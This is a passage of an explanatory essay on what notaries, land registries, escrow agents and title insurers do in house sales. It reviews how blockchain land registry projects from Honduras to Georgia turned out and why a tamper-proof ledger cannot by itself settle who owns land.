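# Blockchain land registries and forecasts that AI will replace trust intermediaries

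## What do notaries, registries, escrow agents and auditors do?

A trust intermediary is a third party that lets strangers deal with each other by checking information, keeping records, holding assets or giving guarantees. Land registries, notaries, escrow agents, title insurers and auditors are all trust intermediaries. From 2015, companies and governments announced that blockchains, a type of shared database that is hard to tamper with, would record land ownership and make several of these intermediaries unnecessary. Removing such a third party from a transaction is called disintermediation. In October 2018 the European Parliament passed a resolution on blockchains with the subtitle "building trust with disintermediation". It asked the European Commission to explore decentralising public registries, including land registries, according to *Smart Contracts, Blockchain and Land Registry*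 by the Barcelona registrar Méndez (2018).

Most of the blockchain land projects stalled or ended, and those that ran left the intermediaries in place. People now make similar forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). Judging these forecasts requires some knowledge of what the intermediaries do. A house sale is a useful example because it involves nearly all of them.

### A house sale in Germany

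German law requires a notary to record every contract to sell land, and a contract without that form is void, according to Bundesportal's *Conditions and procedure for the acquisition of real estate*. The notary has to record both the offer and the acceptance, so a handshake or a signed offer letter has no legal force.

The notary here is a trained lawyer who holds a public office and must advise both sides impartially. Before the appointment, the notary discusses the terms, drafts the contract and checks the land register to see who owns the house and which mortgages or other rights burden it. At the appointment, the notary checks the parties' identities and whether they have the legal capacity to enter into a contract. The notary then reads the whole contract aloud, a step nobody may waive, and explains its consequences before everyone signs.

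The couple still do not own the house, because the contract only obliges the seller to transfer it. Both sides must also declare before the notary that ownership should pass. They usually sign this declaration, called the conveyance, along with the contract. The couple become the owners when the land registry then enters them as such.

Between signature and registration, the seller could take out another mortgage on the house or sell it again. The notary therefore has the registry enter a priority notice, which reserves the house for the buyers. Under Cross Channel Lawyers' *Template German House Sale Agreement*, the buyers must pay within fourteen days after the notary confirms in writing that this notice and other preconditions are in place. According to *Property purchase contract in Germany*, a guide by the estate agent Guthmann Estate, the buyers then pay the seller directly, and the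 notary arranges the registration once the seller confirms receipt. The order of these steps protects both sides, so nobody needs to hold the money in the meantime.

Notaries are liable for their mistakes. The office in its usual form carries professional, civil and criminal liability, according to *A Comparative Model for Contemporary Law Practice*. The state usually pays for mistakes in a register like the German one. Disputes over a sale go to court, although one purpose of the notary's work is to prevent them.

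### The same house in California

In California, other people do the same work. Buyer and seller sign a purchase agreement without a notary, and the buyer's deposit goes to an escrow agent, a neutral third party who holds money and documents until the parties have met agreed conditions and then hands them over. *Surviving the Real Estate "Escrow" Process in California* (2011), from the state's real estate regulator, lists specialised escrow companies, banks, title companies, some lawyers and some brokers as escrow agents.

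The California Department of Real Estate's guide *Escrow* sets out the usual order of steps. The escrow agent orders a preliminary title report from a title company and checks it for anything the parties' instructions do not mention, such as an old debt secured on the house. The agent asks the seller's lender for a pay-off figure, collects inspection reports, gets the buyer's signature on the new loan and waits for the funds to clear. Just before closing, the title company updates its search. If nothing has changed, the agent asks for the deed to be recorded, and pays the seller only after confirming that this has happened.

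The escrow agent has no discretion in this and does not mediate. If the buyer and seller disagree about the deposit, the agent can ask a court to decide who gets it.

When the seller signs the deed, a notary looks at an identity document, takes a thumbprint for the journal and completes a certificate. The deed then goes to the county recorder. Under section 27201 of the California Government Code, the recorder may not refuse it for lack of legal sufficiency. Staff check whether the deed is legible, has the right names and comes with the fee, but not whether it is correct, as San Mateo County's *Recording Requirements* make clear.

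So a forged deed can enter the public record, and the buyer's protection comes instead from a title insurer, a company that covers claims on the house dating from before the purchase. CFPB's *What is owner's title insurance?*, a guide from the US consumer finance regulator, gives the example of a claim by a contractor whom the previous owner never paid.

### Two professions with one name

The notaries in these two sales have little in common beyond the title. A California notary takes a six-hour course, passes an exam and a background check, and files a $15,000 bond, which is small compared with the price of a house. Notaries may not draft legal documents or advise on them, because that counts as practising law. The California Secretary of State's *Notary Public Handbook* (2025) prescribes a certificate that covers the signer's identity and "not the truthfulness, accuracy, or validity of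 that document".

In most countries with civil law, the legal tradition of continental Europe and Latin America, notaries must have a law degree, pass national exams and complete further training, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts. In *Lost in Translation*, Pikoff and Crimmins compared Texas with Mexico City using figures from about 2005. Texas had some 360,000 notaries, or one for every 62 inhabitants, and they could charge at most six dollars. Mexico City had 243, or one for every 37,000, and their fees could run to thousands. Mexican notaries are responsible for the legality of a document's content. Texas prohibits translating "notary public" literally into Spanish, to keep people from confusing the two kinds of notary.

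Korea has civil law but limits its notaries to preparing and authenticating documents, while Florida, a common-law state, has a statute creating civil-law notaries. In Sweden, a land sale must be in writing but needs no notarial act, according to the lawyers Johansson, Weglin and Kinnunen in *Sweden*. A forecast that "AI will replace notaries" therefore implies a much larger change in Germany than in Texas, and almost none for a Swedish house sale.

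### Six functions

Set side by side, the German and Californian sales contain the same six jobs, in different hands:

- Verifying is checking facts, such as who the seller is and whether the house is free of debts.
- Recording is keeping a lasting account that others can consult.
- Holding assets is keeping money or documents safe until the moment to release them.
- Conferring legal effect is performing an act without which the law treats the deal as void, incomplete or weaker.
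- Bearing loss is paying when something turns out to be wrong.
- Settling disputes is deciding who is right when the parties disagree.

A statutory auditor is an outside accountant whom many companies must appoint by law. The auditor tests the annual accounts, largely by sampling, and signs an opinion on whether they give a fair picture. Lenders and shareholders who have never met the directors rely on that opinion. The auditor takes no part in a house sale, but the bank that finances the couple's house has one, who must judge whether its loans are worth what the bank reports.

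| Intermediary | Verifying | Recording | Holding assets | Conferring legal effect | Bearing loss | Settling disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land registry, German type | Documents, consents, existing rights | Yes | No | Yes: ownership passes on entry | Yes, usually through the state | No |
| Land registry, Californian type | Form of the document only | Yes | No | Partly: protects against later buyers | For its own filing failures | No |
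| Civil-law notary | Identity, capacity, register, legality | Yes: keeps the original | Sometimes | Yes: no valid contract without it | For own mistakes | No |
| US notary public | Identity of the signer | Journal of own acts | No | Very little: a certificate for the recorder | For own misconduct or negligence | No |
| Title insurer | Past ownership and debts | Private files | No | No | Yes: this is its business | No |
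| Escrow agent | Whether the parties have met the conditions | Own file | Yes | Little: hands over the deed | For departing from instructions | No: can turn to a court |
| Statutory auditor | Company accounts | Working papers | No | Some: signs a report the law demands | For negligent work | No |

No role in the table has a yes in the last column. Courts settle the disputes, and every role depends on them. The column on loss covers two kinds of liability. Notaries, escrow agents and auditors mostly pay for their own failures, whereas a title insurer, or a state that guarantees its register, may have to pay for somebody else's fraud.

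### Contract rights and property rights

Between signature and registration, the German couple have a contract right but not yet a property right. A contract right holds only against the other party to the agreement, while a property right holds against everyone, including people who took no part in the deal.

If a homeowner signs a contract with one buyer on Monday and another on Tuesday, nobody has entered a priority notice, and Tuesday's buyer is registered first, Tuesday's buyer owns the house. Monday's buyer can sue the seller for compensation, but that claim is worth little if the seller has left the country with both payments. In *Purchase agreement and land register*, on oesterreich.gv.at, the Austrian government warns of "unpleasant surprises" for careless buyers who pay before registration, perhaps believing they already own the land. In *Blockchain's Struggle to Deliver Impersonal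 Exchange*, the economist Arruñada (2017) based his doubts about blockchain land registries on this distinction between owning a property and having a claim against its seller.

Countries use two main methods to turn one kind of right into the other. Under deeds recording, a public office files documents as evidence of ownership without deciding who owns the land. California and Cook County, which includes Chicago, use this method. Recording still has legal effect, since an unrecorded deed in California is void against a later buyer who pays, acts in good faith and records first. But to find out whether the seller owns the land, a buyer has to have someone read the chain of past deeds and form an opinion.

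Under title registration, the public register itself determines who owns the land, usually with a state guarantee. Australia, England, Germany and Spain have such registers. *Hybrid Approaches for Smart Contracts in Land Administration* (2021) explains that if a fraudster sells a house and the registry records an innocent buyer as the owner, the buyer may keep the house and the defrauded owner may get money from the state instead. Méndez objected to treating such a registry as a mere database. He said it also checks whether a transfer complies with the law, protects the entries and insures against its own mistakes. He is a registrar and has a stake in the matter, but the German rules support his main point, because the entry there is part of what makes the buyer an owner.

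Real systems fall on a scale between the two types. In Sweden, the signed transfer documents prove ownership, but the state guarantees the register, with a few exceptions.

### Blockchains, smart contracts and AI agents

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep identical copies of. The computers add new entries in batches, called blocks, after agreeing on them. In Bitcoin, the digital currency that made blockchains famous, specialised users compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error, and the winner adds the next block and earns a payment.

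Hashes protect the ledger against tampering. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if the document changes. Each block contains the hash of the block before it, so if someone alters an old entry, its block no longer matches the hash in the next block and the other computers reject the change. An attacker would in principle need more than half of the network's computing power to force a false version through. In the Swedish land registry design that Arruñada discussed, the ledger holds only the hashes of documents, and the deeds themselves stay in ordinary storage.

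A permissioned ledger, often called a private blockchain, is a shared database that only approved parties may write to. A group of banks and a land registry could run one together. Arruñada argued that the smaller the group, the less a shared ledger adds and the more easily members can manipulate it.

A smart contract is a program that moves digital assets when preset conditions are met. Nick Szabo, who proposed the idea in the 1990s, compared it to a vending machine, which takes the coins and releases the can without a shopkeeper. For a house sale, the rule might be "when the registry enters the buyer, release the price". The program still needs a source to confirm that the entry exists and that the right person asked for it. This is the entry problem, which programmers call the oracle problem. A ledger protects its entries but provides no way to check whether they were true when made.

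An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, such as e-mail, a browser or a database. In the Californian sale, an agent might read the preliminary report, notice a mortgage that the instructions leave out, write to the old lender for a pay-off figure and draft the closing statement. A smart contract cannot read documents in this way, a limit that critics recognized at the time. Arruñada cited the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz, who held that programs would lack the judgment to apply vague contract terms until they had general artificial intelligence. Méndez expected progress in AI to make more complex automatic transactions possible, but doubted that this would extend to most real estate contracts.

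With any of these tools, a pilot is a trial without legal effect. In production use, real transactions depend on the system.

### What "replacement" can mean

A forecast that AI will replace an intermediary can mean any of four things:

- AI does the tasks. Software drafts the couple's contract and checks it against the register, and the notary reads it out and signs.
- Fewer people are in the job, for instance because each notary's office handles more sales with a smaller staff.
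- The law no longer requires the role, so that the couple could buy the house without a notary.
- Someone else bears the liability, perhaps a software company or an insurer that pays when an impostor sells the house.

Automating an intermediary's work is separate from removing the legal requirement to use one. German notaries could use software for all their drafting and still be compulsory, well paid and liable. Swedish law does not require a notary for a land sale, for reasons unrelated to AI.

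A working tool must overcome four barriers before it can replace an intermediary. The legal barrier is a rule that makes the role compulsory, such as the one that voids the couple's handshake. The liability barrier is that someone must be able to afford compensation for errors. The dispute-resolution barrier is that someone must have the authority to hear both sides and reverse a mistake. The coordination barrier is that buyers, lenders, registries and courts must all accept a new system before it is of much use to any of them. Checking facts is a separate difficulty, because someone or something still has to find out whether the seller owns the house.

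## What happened to the blockchain land registries?

Between 2014 and 2018, companies and governments started or announced at least twelve projects to put land records on a blockchain. One, in Georgia, became part of a working land registry. As far as the published record shows, the rest got no further than announcements or trials, and there is no sign that any of them made a notary, registry or escrow agent unnecessary in ordinary house sales. A few new projects have begun since 2025, but so far they have produced mostly plans.

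Graglia and Mellon (2018), in *Blockchain and Property in 2018*, thought that buyers and sellers might one day trade land directly, in minutes instead of weeks or months and for a modest fee instead of thousands of dollars. They cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that blockchains could save $2–4 billion a year in American title insurance alone. Konashevych (2020), in *Constraints and Benefits of the Blockchain Use for Real Estate*, reviewed the best-known projects and found no outstanding success. Most had never got beyond the idea stage. Those with working software used permissioned ledgers, which Konashevych thought offered a public registry no advantage over an ordinary database.

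Both reviews have a slant. Graglia and Mellon worked at New America, a think tank that had co-founded a blockchain organisation with Bitfury, one of the companies they covered. Konashevych favours public blockchains such as Bitcoin, so he was likely to judge permissioned ones harshly. The two reviews still agree on most of what happened.

### Honduras and Ghana

In May 2015 the Texas company Factom announced that Honduras had agreed to let it build a permanent land title record with the technology behind Bitcoin. Factom's president, Peter Kirby, said that bureaucrats had been able to get into the country's existing database and assign themselves beachfront properties. Factom said it would complete a pilot by the end of the year and hoped eventually to put all the government's land titles on the blockchain. The news came only from the company, and the Honduran government's chief of staff did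 not answer several e-mails and calls, according to *Honduras to build land title registry using bitcoin technology* (2015), a Reuters story in The Star.

By December the project had stalled. SiliconANGLE's *Factom's Blockchain Land Registry Tool trial stalls* reported that even the planned prototype had not appeared. Kirby called the project "political in nature" and still hoped it would start in 2016.

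Graglia and Mellon later reconstructed the story with help from Matt Regan, the founder of Factom's partner company Epigraph. Regan and Kirby had travelled to Honduras at their own expense in January 2015, pitched the idea to senior officials and flown home without a formal agreement. In the spring a scandal broke over some $350 million allegedly stolen from the social security institute, and the government had little time for land records. Epigraph eventually got a signed letter of intent. Regan places this after a World Bank presentation in 2016, about a year after the press had reported a deal.

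The letter had little effect. Honduran officials rarely answered e-mails or joined scheduled calls, and the two sides never settled whether to build a new registry or a parallel one. The work remained organisational, and the pilot never began. Regan dates the stall to 2016 and Kirby to 2015, but nobody describes a working system at either date.

Honduras had already spent roughly $100 million on conventional digital land records. By 2015 the data was out of date, and the agency in charge had gone back to paper. The Honduran case is weak evidence about blockchains in particular, because an ordinary database had failed there too.

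In Ghana, a company called Bitland set out in 2014 to register land ownership and rights of use on a blockchain. Konashevych, who interviewed one of its founders, concluded in 2020 that it had never done so.

### The Swedish trial

Sweden had a well-run registry, a stable government and willing banks. Its land registration authority, Lantmäteriet, sponsored a trial from June 2016 to June 2018 with the blockchain company ChromaWay, the consultancy Kairos Future and the telecommunications company Telia. Two mortgage banks, SBAB and Landshypotek, joined in the second phase.

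The registry had been digital since the 1970s, but sales still relied on paper. McMurren, Young and Verhulst (2018), in *Addressing Transaction Costs Through Blockchain and Identity in Swedish Land Transfers*, describe how the parties signed contracts by hand and sent them by post. Lantmäteriet learned of a sale only near the end, when the buyer's bank sent in the application. On average, the land was transferred four months after the parties signed the contract. People had to resubmit between 4 and 7 per cent of applications because of errors.

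In 2016, ChromaWay's chief executive, Henrik Hjelte, predicted that digital signatures at every step would cut the time for a sale from about three months to "less than a day or a few days" (Bitcoin Magazine, *Sweden Conducts Trials of a Blockchain Smart Contracts Technology for Land Registry*). The project's backers also spoke of saving more than €100 million a year.

The trial system connected the buyer, the seller, their banks, the estate agent and the land registry. Each had an app or a professional interface and signed with a digital identity from Telia. A smart contract fixed the order of the steps. For example, the sale could not move on until the buyer's bank had signed that it had received the purchase price and sent the contract to the registry, and the registry had then signed its approval. All the participants could see how far the sale had got. ChromaWay's ledger was permissioned,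 but the system also wrote a summary of its records to a public blockchain.

*Hybrid Approaches for Smart Contracts in Land Administration* reports that a redesigned procedure cut the number of manual steps in a sale from 34 to 13 in a test environment. This is the most precise result from any of the projects. However, the published results give no completion time for a real sale, so Hjelte's forecast that sales would take days instead of months was never properly tested.

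It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the blockchain. Hjelte acknowledged that digital signatures would save time even with an ordinary central database, but argued that the blockchain added a history that nobody could alter. *Hybrid Approaches* similarly concedes that many of the benefits came from digitising paper steps, and that none of the three trials it covers compared a blockchain's costs and benefits with those of other digital tools. This admission has some credibility because one of the paper's authors worked for ChromaWay and the paper relied mainly on the company's published material.

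The system never had legal effect. In July 2017 the news site Cointelegraph reported that Sweden had officially started using a blockchain to register land. McMurren and colleagues repeat the claim that official use had begun on a small scale, but they also state that the project had not carried out any binding transfers by mid-2018. In March 2018 Lantmäteriet was drawing up a shortlist of applicants for the first real sales. The project then halted because Swedish law did not accept electronic signatures on property sales, and it was still on hold in 2021 for the same reason.

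Even if the trial had fully succeeded, the banks, the estate agent and the registry would have kept their roles and worked faster. Hjelte said in 2016 that the company did not intend to put tokens representing houses on a blockchain, and wanted to improve the sales procedure around the existing registers. In a 2019 demonstration that Konashevych reviewed, the government agency and the participating intermediaries still had to approve each transaction.

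### New South Wales and British Columbia

ChromaWay took the same software to two other advanced registries in 2018, for narrower tasks.

In the Australian state of New South Wales, a private company runs the land registry under a 35-year government concession. From January to October 2018, it tested a blockchain for removing repaid mortgages from the register. Lenders and owners file 20,000 to 25,000 of these removals a month, more than any other type of transaction. At the time, they filed fewer than a fifth of them fully electronically. The procedure was so awkward that some owners who had paid off their debt didn't realise the mortgage was still on the register. Under the new design, the owner could start the removal without waiting for the lender.

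The registry company approved the prototype as meeting its technical requirements, but the prototype never connected to the live register, and by 2021 the company had not started choosing a system for real use. Australia also already had PEXA, a national platform for electronic property transfers that does not use a blockchain. PEXA had taken more than a decade to build and provided many of the same benefits.

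British Columbia, in Canada, is a rarer case in which a blockchain and a conventional database were developed side by side for the same job. People who have agreed to buy a flat in an unfinished building sometimes sell their purchase contract to someone else before the building is ready. The province wanted these resales reported for tax and planning purposes, so its Land Title and Survey Authority had to create a reporting system from scratch.

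Between June and October 2018 the authority tested a blockchain prototype while also developing a version with a central database. The prototype had no significant technical problems, and it let the tax office check the state of any transfer at any time. The authority nevertheless deployed the central database version. *Hybrid Approaches for Smart Contracts in Land Administration* attributes the choice to the difficulty of scaling up the prototype and of managing the change among the agencies and other parties involved.

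This comparison is informative because two of the usual explanations for failure hardly apply. The function was new, so there was no old system to defend, and the software did what it was meant to do. The published account shows that the authority preferred the database, but it gives no cost or speed figures for either version, so it is unclear whether the database was also the better technology.

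*Hybrid Approaches* rates all three ChromaWay trials at step four on a nine-step scale that NASA developed to judge how close a technology is to real use. Step four means the parts work in a laboratory, while step nine means the system has been shown to work in operation.

### Georgia

Georgia's registry is the main success story and the only early project that clearly reached daily use. In April 2016, the country's National Agency of Public Registry and Bitfury, a company that had grown large by mining Bitcoin, agreed to pilot a blockchain for land titles. The resulting system is still a popular example of what blockchains can do for governments.

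*Integration of Blockchain Technology into a Land Registration System for Immutable Traceability* (Lazuashvili, Norta and Draheim, 2019) describes each step of a sale under the system. The buyer and seller visit an agency office, where an official checks their identities and takes their joint application. The agency produces a PDF extract from the register, signs it digitally, adds a time stamp and saves it on its own server. Software then computes a hash of each new file, combines many hashes into one, and places it in a Bitcoin transaction. The agency publishes the result on its website.

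Registration still takes one to four days, and the blockchain step adds about ten minutes. The agency's own procedure still makes the buyer the owner, and no intermediary lost its role. Lazuashvili and colleagues describe the blockchain as an add-on and compare it to an advanced archive. Owners can now check that an extract is genuine and unaltered, which has some value in a country with a history of corrupt record-keeping.

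Georgia cleaned up its land registration before it introduced a blockchain, as U4's *Anti-corruption reforms have been successful in Georgia* (2022) points out, though admirers often credit the blockchain. U4 is a Norwegian centre that advises aid agencies on corruption. Georgia replaced its old registries in 2004, after the Rose Revolution changed its government. The new agency funded itself from its fees, digitised its maps and ownership records, and simplified its procedures. People who had once paid a bribe for fast service could now pay an official fee for it.

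U4 illustrates the change with survey figures for the Civil Registry, which handles birth certificates, passports and identity records. In 2004, 97 per cent of respondents considered it the most corrupt agency in the country, and two years later 97 per cent considered it free of corruption. The figures don't cover land, but they are relevant because the government reformed the land registry in a similar way at the same time. They date from ten years before the blockchain arrived.

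Later figures show no obvious further gain. Georgia's score on the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries by how corrupt their whole public sector appears, rose strongly after 2004 and levelled off after 2016, but a small change in one agency would barely affect that score. The World Bank's ranking for ease of registering property is more relevant. Georgia came third in the 2016 edition, according to Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency, and fifth in 2019, according to *Harnessing Blockchain to Facilitate Digital Transformation* (Ahma and Al-Saleh, 2021). These high rankings suggest the registry was already good, and they left Georgia little room to rise.

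Nobody seems to have checked whether the blockchain repaid its cost. U4 reports that no research compared it with other solutions before the pilot began, and that nobody evaluated results such as cost efficiency. The pilot came about largely because Bitfury was already in Georgia and encouraged the government to try the technology. The company had received cheap loans, almost free land and subsidised electricity there.

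U4 took these findings from a 2019 thesis by Lazuashvili, so the two sources are one piece of research. The research draws on documents and eight interviews, some with staff of the agency and Bitfury. All eight interviewees called the project a success and mentioned better security, transparency or traceability, but Lazuashvili and colleagues found no specific measures to support that judgment. They concluded that the extra layer made the service more expensive to run, although Bitfury was covering the expense.

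Progress on the larger promises has been slow. In early 2017 the agency and Bitfury signed a second memorandum to extend the system to sales, new titles, mortgages, rentals and notary services (Unlock Blockchain, 2017). In 2021 Ahma and Al-Saleh, two lawyers at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, still described the system as a central database with hashes on a blockchain. The wider uses they discussed, such as smart contracts for data entry and property auctions, were proposals. DevelopmentAid's *Blockchain technology simplifies land registration in Georgia* reports around one million registered processes, which is large-scale use for a country of 3.7 million people, but lists sales handled entirely by blockchain as a future aim.

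Georgia has since changed partners. In late 2025 its Ministry of Justice signed a memorandum with Hedera, a company-backed blockchain platform. The National Agency of Public Registry's *A new concept for transferring data to the blockchain network* (2025) announced a working group on moving the registry's data. In spring 2026 the deputy justice minister presented what the agency's *The Deputy Minister of Justice presented an innovative vision* (2026) calls a vision for tokenising property, which means representing ownership of a building by digital tokens that people can trade.

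*Groundbreaking Smart Contracts in Land Registration* (Jashiashvili and Grigolia, 2026) reports on the introduction of "smart contracts" at Georgia's land registry. If these complete ordinary sales automatically, they would be a bigger change than the hashes were. However, the keywords in the paper's summary include legislation, e-governance and AI but not blockchain, so the contracts may well run on conventional software.

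### Ukraine, Cook County and other trials

Ukraine had two separate projects that are often treated as one. Bitfury announced a partnership with the government in 2017 and planned to hash the country's property records, much as it had in Georgia. Bitfury later abandoned the plan, according to Konashevych.

The other project belonged to Propy, a Californian company that wanted to become an "Amazon for real estate" and let people trade property directly by 2020. In the autumn of 2017, a developer used its platform to sell a property in Kyiv to Michael Arrington, a co-founder of the technology site TechCrunch, who paid $60,000 in cryptocurrency. The parties also recorded the transfer on paper in the legal registry, and ownership still depended on that record. The deed gave the address of the blockchain entry, as Graglia and Mellon note. Propy presented the deal as a world first, and news outlets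 wrote that someone had bought a house on a blockchain.

In January 2018, Propy announced its next pilot, with the city clerk of South Burlington, a small city in the US state of Vermont. The pilot was planned in four stages. In the first, Propy would deliver ordinary paper deeds with a blockchain address on them. In the last, its software would replace the city's land records system. By early February the clerk had not received any deeds, but that was only a few weeks after the start, so it is weak evidence of how the pilot ended.

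In Cook County, Illinois, the company Velox.re demonstrated how hashes on a blockchain could support the land records. Konashevych reports that it then gave up this line of work. Another start-up, Ubitquity, completed a pilot in Brazil by 2018. Its platform also ran alongside the existing records, which remained authoritative.

The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had a more ambitious plan and asked ChromaWay for a blockchain system to replace the technology in its land registry. Land disputes are common there, and officials worried that someone could alter the central database without permission. In early 2018 the state and ChromaWay were moving from a proof of concept to a first phase of development. U4, citing a news report from that year, describes a registry that struggles to make sure the information entering the blockchain is correct. U4 does not establish whether the system went into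 production.

Graglia and Mellon found that almost all the companies they studied had set up a registry parallel to the official one, usually because their projects were so limited in scope. A parallel registry is easy to launch because no law has to change and no official has to give anything up, but for the same reason nothing depends on it.

### Projects since 2025

The largest new American project is in Bergen County, New Jersey. In 2025 the county clerk signed a five-year contract with Balcony, a local company, to digitise 370,000 deeds to property worth about $240 billion and move them to a blockchain. Balcony expects to cut deed processing time by more than 90 per cent and to reduce fraud, disputes and errors, according to *New Jersey County to Move Property Deeds to Blockchain* (2025), published by ALTA, the trade association of American title insurers. Title insurers would lose business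 if title disputes became rare.

Banking Dive reported that the partners call the project the largest of its kind in US history. *Setting the Example*, an article on the deed-services site deeds.com, reports that the county will pay $100,000 a year, or about 27 cents per deed. The article's headline describes the migration as already under way, but its text describes it as still to come. The 90 per cent figure is also a forecast by the seller, much like Hjelte's in 2016.

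Bergen County's plan keeps the public recorder. The clerk's office is Balcony's customer, and it would get a searchable chain of titles for the county's 70 municipalities, better protected against tampering and ransomware. If Balcony delivers, the office will continue to do its job with a new layer of technology, as in Georgia. Much of the benefit would again come from digitising scattered records.

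Dubai has been working on blockchains for about as long as Sweden. In 2016 the American company ConsenSys began building an application with Dubai Properties, a large real estate developer, as part of the emirate's drive to put all government transactions on a blockchain. The product, Landstream, was more a tool for a developer's paperwork than a land registry. It let the developer, its customers and its partners sign documents digitally, and ConsenSys planned to put it into regular use in March 2018.

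Dubai's newer plan goes further by dividing properties into tokens, so that several people can each own a fraction, and tying the tokens to official government records, according to Finance Magnates' *Georgia Advances Land Registry and Real Estate Tokenization Following Dubai*. The Kyiv sale had no such link. A token in a parallel registry is at best evidence of a deal, but one that the land authority recognises could carry a property right. The system would then still depend on the land authority.

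In October 2026, more than eleven years after the Honduran announcement, Hanoi's city government approved a plan to test blockchains in managing land records, according to *Hà Nội thử nghiệm blockchain trong quản lý hồ sơ đất đai*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Kinh Tế Đô Thị. The possible uses include registering changes to land rights and handling compensation for people who have to move.

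### How the projects turned out

The table sorts the projects by the furthest stage each is known to have reached. For most of the early projects, that information dates from 2018 to 2022.

| Outcome | Project | Furthest point reported | Legal effect of the blockchain record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never started | Honduras, Factom and Epigraph (2015) | Letter of intent | None |
| Never started | Ghana, Bitland (2014) | Company active, no registry delivered | None |
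| Never started | Ukraine, Bitfury (2017) | Plan announced, then abandoned | None |
| Trial only | Sweden, ChromaWay (2016–18) | Working test system, 34 manual steps cut to 13 | None |
| Trial only | New South Wales, ChromaWay (2018) | Prototype met technical requirements | None |
| Trial only | British Columbia, ChromaWay (2018) | Prototype worked, authority chose a conventional system | None |
| Trial only | Cook County, Velox.re | Demonstration | None reported |
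| Trial only | Ukraine, Propy (2017) | One publicised sale | None: the paper registration counted |
| Trial only | South Burlington, Propy (2018) | Pilot announced, no deeds in the first weeks | None reported |
| Trial only | Brazil, Ubitquity (by 2018) | Completed pilot beside existing records | None reported |
| Trial only | Andhra Pradesh, ChromaWay (2017) | Moving from proof of concept to development | None reported |
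| Added to an existing registry | Georgia, Bitfury (2016) | Daily use, around one million processes | Evidence that an extract is unaltered; ownership comes from the register |
| Replaced an intermediary | No project | – | – |
| Too early to sort | Bergen County, Dubai's tokens, Georgia with Hedera, Hanoi | Contracts, plans and approved trials | None so far reported |

None of the twelve early projects replaced an intermediary. On its own, that result rules out a high success rate but not a modest one, because the sample is small. If each project independently had a one-in-ten chance of replacing an intermediary, all twelve would fail 28 per cent of the time. Even if each had a 22 per cent chance, all twelve would fail about once in twenty tries.

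The twelve projects were not independent either. ChromaWay worked on four of them, and Bitfury and Propy on two each, which together make up two thirds of the list. Several projects also never tried to replace anyone. The Swedish trial kept all six participants by design, and Georgia wanted a security layer. It would be unfair to the people who ran these projects to count them as failed attempts to remove intermediaries, but the commentators who promised that result were wrong.

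Projects also got onto the list because they were publicized. Companies announce pilots to attract customers and investors, but few announce when a pilot ends. Graglia and Mellon chose their six companies partly because they could reach the people in charge. The list is probably missing small trials that failed quietly and useful, routine systems that registries run without publicity.

A full replacement would be much harder to miss, because legislators would usually have to change the law, the displaced profession would protest, and the company responsible would advertise it. The empty row in the table is therefore better evidence than the exact split between projects that never started and projects that stopped after a trial.

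## Why could a tamper-proof record not settle who owns land?

In 2017, while companies were still announcing new blockchain land projects, the economist Arruñada argued that they were working on the easier half of the problem. A ledger keeps a record safe, but most of the difficulty in running a land registry is in finding out what to record. *Prospects of Blockchain in Contract and Property* (Arruñada, 2020) expanded the argument and applied it to the pilots in Sweden, Georgia and the United States.

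### Rights against people who took no part

The argument starts from what buyers want: a house that is theirs against everyone, not just a claim against the seller.

For a few assets, possession is the only right that matters. Anyone who has a banknote, or the secret key to a bitcoin, can spend it, so a ledger only needs to record who holds it. But a house can have an owner, a tenant, a bank with a mortgage and a neighbour with a right of way at the same time. A Bitcoin textbook by Arvind Narayanan and colleagues illustrates blockchain property with a car. When the owner sells it, the old key fob stops working and the buyer's fob starts the engine. Arruñada replied that such a sale transfers only control of the car. The fob does not protect the claim of a bank that has lent money against the car, and changing the lock on a house does not cancel its mortgage.

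A right against everyone would be worth little if two other people could sign it away. Consent is therefore central to property in Arruñada's *Property Enforcement as Organized Consent*: a property right changes only if its holder agrees. Suppose Carl sells Ben a house that belongs to Olga. Ben may be able to sue Carl, but Olga still owns the house. A ledger can prove beyond doubt that Carl and Ben made a deal, but that doesn't affect Olga's ownership, because neither of them could agree on her behalf.

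Title registration makes an exception to this rule to protect innocent buyers. But the exception exists only because a legislature wrote it, and a registry or court still has to decide whether it applies.

Blockchains have their own form of consent, in which a majority of the computers must accept each new block. Arruñada compared the people who run those computers to spectators, who have no stake in the house. Olga does have a stake, but she may never have used the system. Some rights also arise without any transaction that a ledger could record, such as when children inherit from a dead owner or a court seizes a debtor's flat.

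Someone therefore has to look for people outside the deal who may have claims, compare those claims and remove the contradictions, which Arruñada calls purging. Whoever does this must be neutral towards those people, so buyers and sellers everywhere may choose their own lawyer or notary, but never the registrar or the judge. According to *Titling Systems* (Arruñada, 2025), the registry produces information about the claims, and the judge relies on it to decide which claim takes priority.

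The Swedish trial's designers hoped that the registry would almost never have to refuse a sale, because the software would not let the parties sign until they had supplied all the legally required information. They assumed that refusals came mainly from clerical mistakes. Arruñada allowed that this might be true of most refusals, but thought the important ones were those that stop a dubious or fraudulent sale from harming someone outside it. A complete form does not prevent such sales. He presented this view as likely but gave no figures to support it.

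### Could a ledger do the clearing too?

In theory, a tamper-proof record could settle who owns land if it listed every right in every plot and every holder personally approved or refused each change. No holder would be left out, so nobody would need to search for any. Arruñada conceded this but objected to the conditions.

The law would have to limit property rights to a short, closed list of types so that a program could handle all of them. *A proposal of a new pattern for a Land Registry* describes a registry run by algorithms alone, and even this ambitious design requires both a closed list of rights and transfer rules like Germany's. People whose arrangements no longer fit the shorter list would be left with only contract rights.

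Everyone would also have to guard their own digital keys and judge every proposal that might affect their home. Arruñada doubted that many people want this. Most people who trade bitcoin, a much simpler asset, leave their keys with an exchange or a storage service.

A registry can automate its review without a blockchain. In New Zealand, solicitors have been able to change the land register directly since 2009, subject to automatic checks. Arruñada thought it an open question how well this works, and the system still relies on trained professionals to enter the changes.

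The need to protect outsiders is a stronger reason for keeping registries than for keeping notaries. Arruñada expected blockchains to spread more easily into notarial work, because notaries serve parties who have chosen them and much of their work is checking identities and arranging a simultaneous exchange of money and documents. Yet none of the twelve early projects displaced notaries either, so the need to protect outsiders cannot fully explain why blockchains have not replaced these intermediaries.

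### The life of a forged deed

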